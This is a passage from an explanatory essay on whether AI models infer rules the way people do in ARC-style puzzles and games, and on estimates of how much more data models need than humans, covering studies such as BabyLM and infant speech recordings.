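A solver can get an ARC grid right for the wrong reason, as with the rule about green on the left and right. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The models, which included o3, had to give the output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether the rule expressed the intended idea.

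When the models received the grids as text, the best ones produced about as many correct outputs as people did. But their rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did, and relied more often on surface features. Text makes such features easy to find because each colour appears as a digit. In a hypothetical example, the intended rule is to remove the smallest object, but a model might notice instead that the removed object always has the highest digit. When the models received the grids as pictures, they gave far fewer correct outputs, but in many cases they stated the right rule and failed to apply it.

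These results are imperfect evidence against the models. If the smallest object also has the highest digit in every example, a rule based on either feature fits, and preferring the one based on size reflects human priors. A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid. The models are from 2025, and a similar study of Astra or Opus 5 could find something different.

Games make shortcuts harder to sustain. A rule that happens to work on level 1 also has to work on the harder levels that follow, and the player sees at once when an action has an unexpected result. Researchers can also use recordings to compare a model's reasoning with its moves, as ARC Prize did with 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In a similar analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol, which Alberto quotes, ARC Prize found that the model almost always worked out a game's basic mechanics but lost when it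 had to combine what it had learned into a longer plan. Sol's score of 7.8% therefore shows that it played badly, but not necessarily that it was bad at finding rules. The deleted reasoning may account for some of the bad planning.

The newest models write their rules more formally. Opus 5 translated some tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which testers hadn't seen a model do before. Astra went further in its symbolic descriptions of the games. ARC Prize reports that it stated the mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had developed for tracking the game and planning moves. An entry might read "bar −1 per move; red tile + gap → bridge" (an invented example).

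The model can test such a rule with a single action. Rules in program induction can also be tested, but here the model invents the language as well as the program. The shorthand also takes up little space, which matters if the model can carry forward only its notes.

Astra probably used its notes to choose moves in the runs that scored up to 62.7%. With the Standard harness, it started each turn without its earlier reasoning, so anything it still knew about the game had to come from the notes and the record of moves, or be worked out again. Astra might still have written down a rule and chosen its moves in some other way. Researchers could check this by changing one rule in the notes, such as the direction in which a tile slides, and seeing whether the next moves follow the altered rule.

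The rule in the notes may still differ from the designer's. For instance, the notes might limit bridge-making to red tiles when all tiles can do it, because only red ones ever meet a gap. With the Provider Adapter, outsiders can check even less, because only OpenAI can read the reasoning that the model carries from one move to the next.

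## How much data humans and machines need

The amount of text a model is trained on is easier to estimate than the amount of practice it has had on games. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, compared that text with the language a person takes in by adulthood and found a difference "close to a million fold". He concludes that people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way than current models.

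### Words heard and words read

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that makes 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 23 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many words as the 18-year-old has heard and read. Patel's millionfold difference would require 200 trillion training tokens, so it holds only in the upper part of his range.

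Estimates for the person vary too. Older studies found that young children heard a few million words of adult speech a year. At three million a year, the total would be 54 million by age 18. The web page *AI Learning Efficiency* uses a deliberately high estimate of 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which would total 473 million by the same age. Depending on the estimate, the model has read about 50,000 to 430,000 times as much as the person.

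However, the person and the model end up with different abilities. No 18-year-old can answer questions on law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages. If a model needed only a tenth of the text to match the 18-year-old, the ratio would be ten times smaller.

Comparing people and models at a toddler's level of ability is fairer, and people still do better. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the cognitive scientist Michael Frank says that toddlers begin to form sentences after 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 trained on 30 million words produces nonsense. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was not designed to learn from so little text.

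### What children see

Children also learn from what they see, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that when this is counted, they receive more data than language models do. In slides from 2024, he counted two million optic nerve fibres that each carry ten bytes a second. Over the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in its first four years, they carry about 1,150 terabytes. A language model's ten trillion training tokens, at two bytes each, take up 20 terabytes, so the child has received 57 times as much data.

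*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, corrects this calculation. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about ten bits a second, not ten bytes, and the two eyes see mostly the same things. The post estimates that a person receives 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12. Text also contains less information than its storage size suggests, about four bits per token. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens therefore contain 1.3 × 10^14 bits, so the 12-year-old has still received about 18 times as much information.

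Patel counts tokens instead of bits and gets the opposite result. He estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, the model has 330 times as much data as the person. The result depends heavily on how sight is converted into tokens. If each image becomes 256 tokens (an invented figure), seeing one image per second for 16 waking hours a day over 18 years makes 97 billion tokens, and 30 images per second make 2.9 trillion.

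Patel's better argument is that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Nearly all sensory data is visual, so a blind child receives a small fraction of what a sighted one does and still learns to speak and reason. The amount of visual data therefore can't explain why people need so few words. The senses may still matter in another way. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at one only has to attach a label to something it can already pick out, while a model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from other words. Blind children can attach labels to things they touch or hear.

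### Evolution as earlier training

If evolution counts as training, people have had far more experience than any model. Five hundred million years of ancestry contain about 28 million 18-year periods. But these ancestors could pass on what they had seen only through the genome, which has about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is 0.75 gigabytes (Patel says three gigabytes), and only part of it concerns the brain. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel infers that evolution supplied good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime.

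The genome is too small to store detailed knowledge of the world, but a useful prior can be very short. In the regression problem with 20 unknown weights, the assumption that only two of them differ from zero can be stated in one sentence, and it reduced the number of examples needed from 20 to three. A genome could encode similarly short priors that greatly reduce the amount of data a child needs.

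An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), described in the LessWrong post, suggests how much such assumptions help people. The researchers disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could not recognise things like ladders and monsters. When all the main visual cues were missing, people needed over 20 minutes instead of under two, and they explored almost at random. Most of these changes hardly affected an AI agent on a similar game, because it had never relied on such cues.

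The experiment doesn't separate inherited assumptions from learned ones, such as that keys open doors. Even when an ability appears very early, it can be hard to tell whether it is inherited or learned. Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought* describes brain scans of 130 two-month-olds, whose brain activity already differed between categories such as birds and trees, but babies that age have been awake for hundreds of hours.

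Each way of counting suits a different question:

| What counts as the person's data | Amount | DeepSeek-V4's training text in comparison | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 18 | 210 million words | 110,000 times as much | How much more text do current methods use? |
| Visual signals by age 12 | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | One eighteenth as much | Do children learn from little data overall? |
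| The genome | At most 6 × 10^9 bits | 22,000 times as much | How much knowledge could be inborn? |

None of these figures tells a user how many examples a trained model will need for a new task.

### Models with a child's share of language

A more direct approach is to train a model on no more language than a child gets. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers do this with up to about 100 million words, the challenge's rough estimate of what a child has heard by age 13. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish news report, says that transformers learned syntax from this much data but did not have the same success in understanding the physical world. Many entrants gave their models easy material first, but the LessWrong post reports that this helped little.

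The syntax result removes most of the millionfold gap in data between humans and machines for one part of language. Models must use the trillions of further words mainly to learn other things, such as facts and how to reason about them.

Video hasn't yet made up for what the text lacks. DonanımHaber describes a 2024 study in which a model learned to recognise simple objects, such as a ball, from the head camera of a single baby. A newer test, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, uses about a thousand hours of such footage from babies and small children. Leading models did worse than expected on these recordings, which are far messier than the usual training images.

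For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026), Princeton researchers recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience* (2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues trained a separate network for each of eight of these children, using the 6 to 27 million words of speech around that child.

Each network began with random weights and received the speech in the order it occurred. One part learned to divide the sound into 20-millisecond units of 512 kinds, and another learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the network had confidently predicted nearly all of it at least 15 times in different contexts.

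The network for a girl called Coral learned 38 of the 39 English speech sounds in about 15 months of simulated time, missing only the middle consonant of "measure", which was too rare in her home. By 24 months it had learned nearly all of the 649 words on a standard checklist, and thousands of words altogether. It needed most of the recordings to do this. With 30% of each day's speech it learned only 80 words from the checklist, and with 10% it learned none.

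The network also needed repetition, and learned well only after 25 to 30 passes through the speech in total, so a year's ten million words amounted to 250 to 300 million words of training. At the end of each simulated day, it trained again on earlier speech, with recent days more likely to be selected. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the way the brain replays memories during sleep.

Across the eight children, the networks reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the child on average. The researchers had tuned three settings for each child, partly using the ages at which that child knew 50 words and half of the checklist, which makes this match less impressive. The order in which the networks learned nouns is better evidence because the researchers did not tune the settings to match it. It agreed well with the children's order where the recordings were long enough, but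 the networks and the children may both have learned the most common nouns first.

The networks also had an easier task than the children. Raviv and colleagues transcribed the recordings automatically and had a speech program read the text aloud in clear voices, which removed noise, overlapping speakers and natural intonation. Learning a word also means much less for a network than for a child. Coral can fetch a ball when asked, whereas her network can only predict how the word will sound. The researchers didn't test grammar. The study makes it plausible that a learner can find the sounds and words of a language in ordinary household speech without inborn knowledge of either, but it doesn't show that a network can learn to talk from what a toddler hears.

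### Getting more out of the same data

If data is the bottleneck, a developer could try a larger model, since larger models need less data to predict equally well. The LessWrong post suggests that this explains part of the human advantage, because the brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have parameters. Patel replies that size can't explain much, and his argument follows from a standard formula for a model's prediction error:

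error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to many training runs. In the 2022 paper that introduced the formula, α is about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between N and D to minimise the error, the second term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the third. An infinitely large model would have no second term, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. This would let the developer reduce the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is still far short of thousands.

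The argument is sound for models that developers train in the usual way, but a better training method would change the constants. The LessWrong post describes several:

- **Repetition.** Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text.
- **Artificial data first.** Lee and colleagues (2026) began with 160 million tokens from grids whose cells change according to random rules. The model then learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Ten times as many tokens of web text helped less, so the benefit came from practice at inferring rules, much as with the Prior-Fitted Language Model.
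- **Rewriting.** Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn one document into another on a related subject, and used it to generate more text from the same collection. On question answering, this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought.

These gains are small compared with a factor of 100,000. The largest savings have come from games, where a system can learn to predict what its actions will do and then practise in its own simulation. EfficientZero V2 (2024) played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours and beat the human score on 15. It could fail badly in the others, such as *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for a person.

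Most of these methods save data by using more computation. Raviv and colleagues' network also did this, going over each day's speech 25 times. The LessWrong post therefore predicts that systems that learn from little data will take a lot of computation to train. The researcher Steven Byrnes disagrees. He thinks that the brain uses a much better algorithm, and that someone who found it could train a system with human-level ability on a single gaming graphics card.

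### Does the gap matter once a model is trained?

The usual defence of current models is that developers pay for the data once and users benefit many times. Patel accepts this for common work. Suppose, using invented figures, that producing the training data for a skill costs $1 million and teaching the skill to one employee costs $2,000. Ignoring running costs, the model is cheaper once it does the work of more than 500 newly trained employees. If only 20 people in the world need the skill, teaching them is cheaper, unless a model can learn it from a few examples in the prompt.

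The main disagreement is over how often a model can learn from very few examples. According to the LessWrong post, a leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example because pretraining has taught it enough concepts. Its author thinks teenagers can likewise learn to drive in a few dozen hours because they have had almost two decades of experience with moving objects. Patel replies that earlier training should then make every later skill easy to learn, and for models it doesn't. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, even though the model has already read trillions of words, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

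Byrnes makes a similar objection about driving. If prior experience were all that separated teenagers from machines, someone could teach a known algorithm to drive by giving it 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in a car. That would be far easier than what the makers of self-driving cars have had to do, yet nobody has managed it. The post's author partly blames the small computers in cars, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. No one has built such a system, so this estimate is a guess.

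Patel's case is weaker where a computer can check the answers. He counts the hundreds or thousands of attempts that a model makes at each training problem as part of its inefficiency. But the two million attempts at the sail problem needed only one example and the computation to run them. In programming and mathematics, a developer can often give a model more practice by adding computation instead of examples.

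There is no such substitute when every attempt has to happen in the real world. If only 40 patients have ever had a certain disease, money can't produce a thousand more case records by next year, and a model will have to rely on what it has learned about other diseases. Robotics may be the clearest present example. Patel says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to train robots for complex, open-ended work. The person has spent a lifetime using their own arms, and robots have nothing comparable to the internet's text from which to learn a broad prior about movement.
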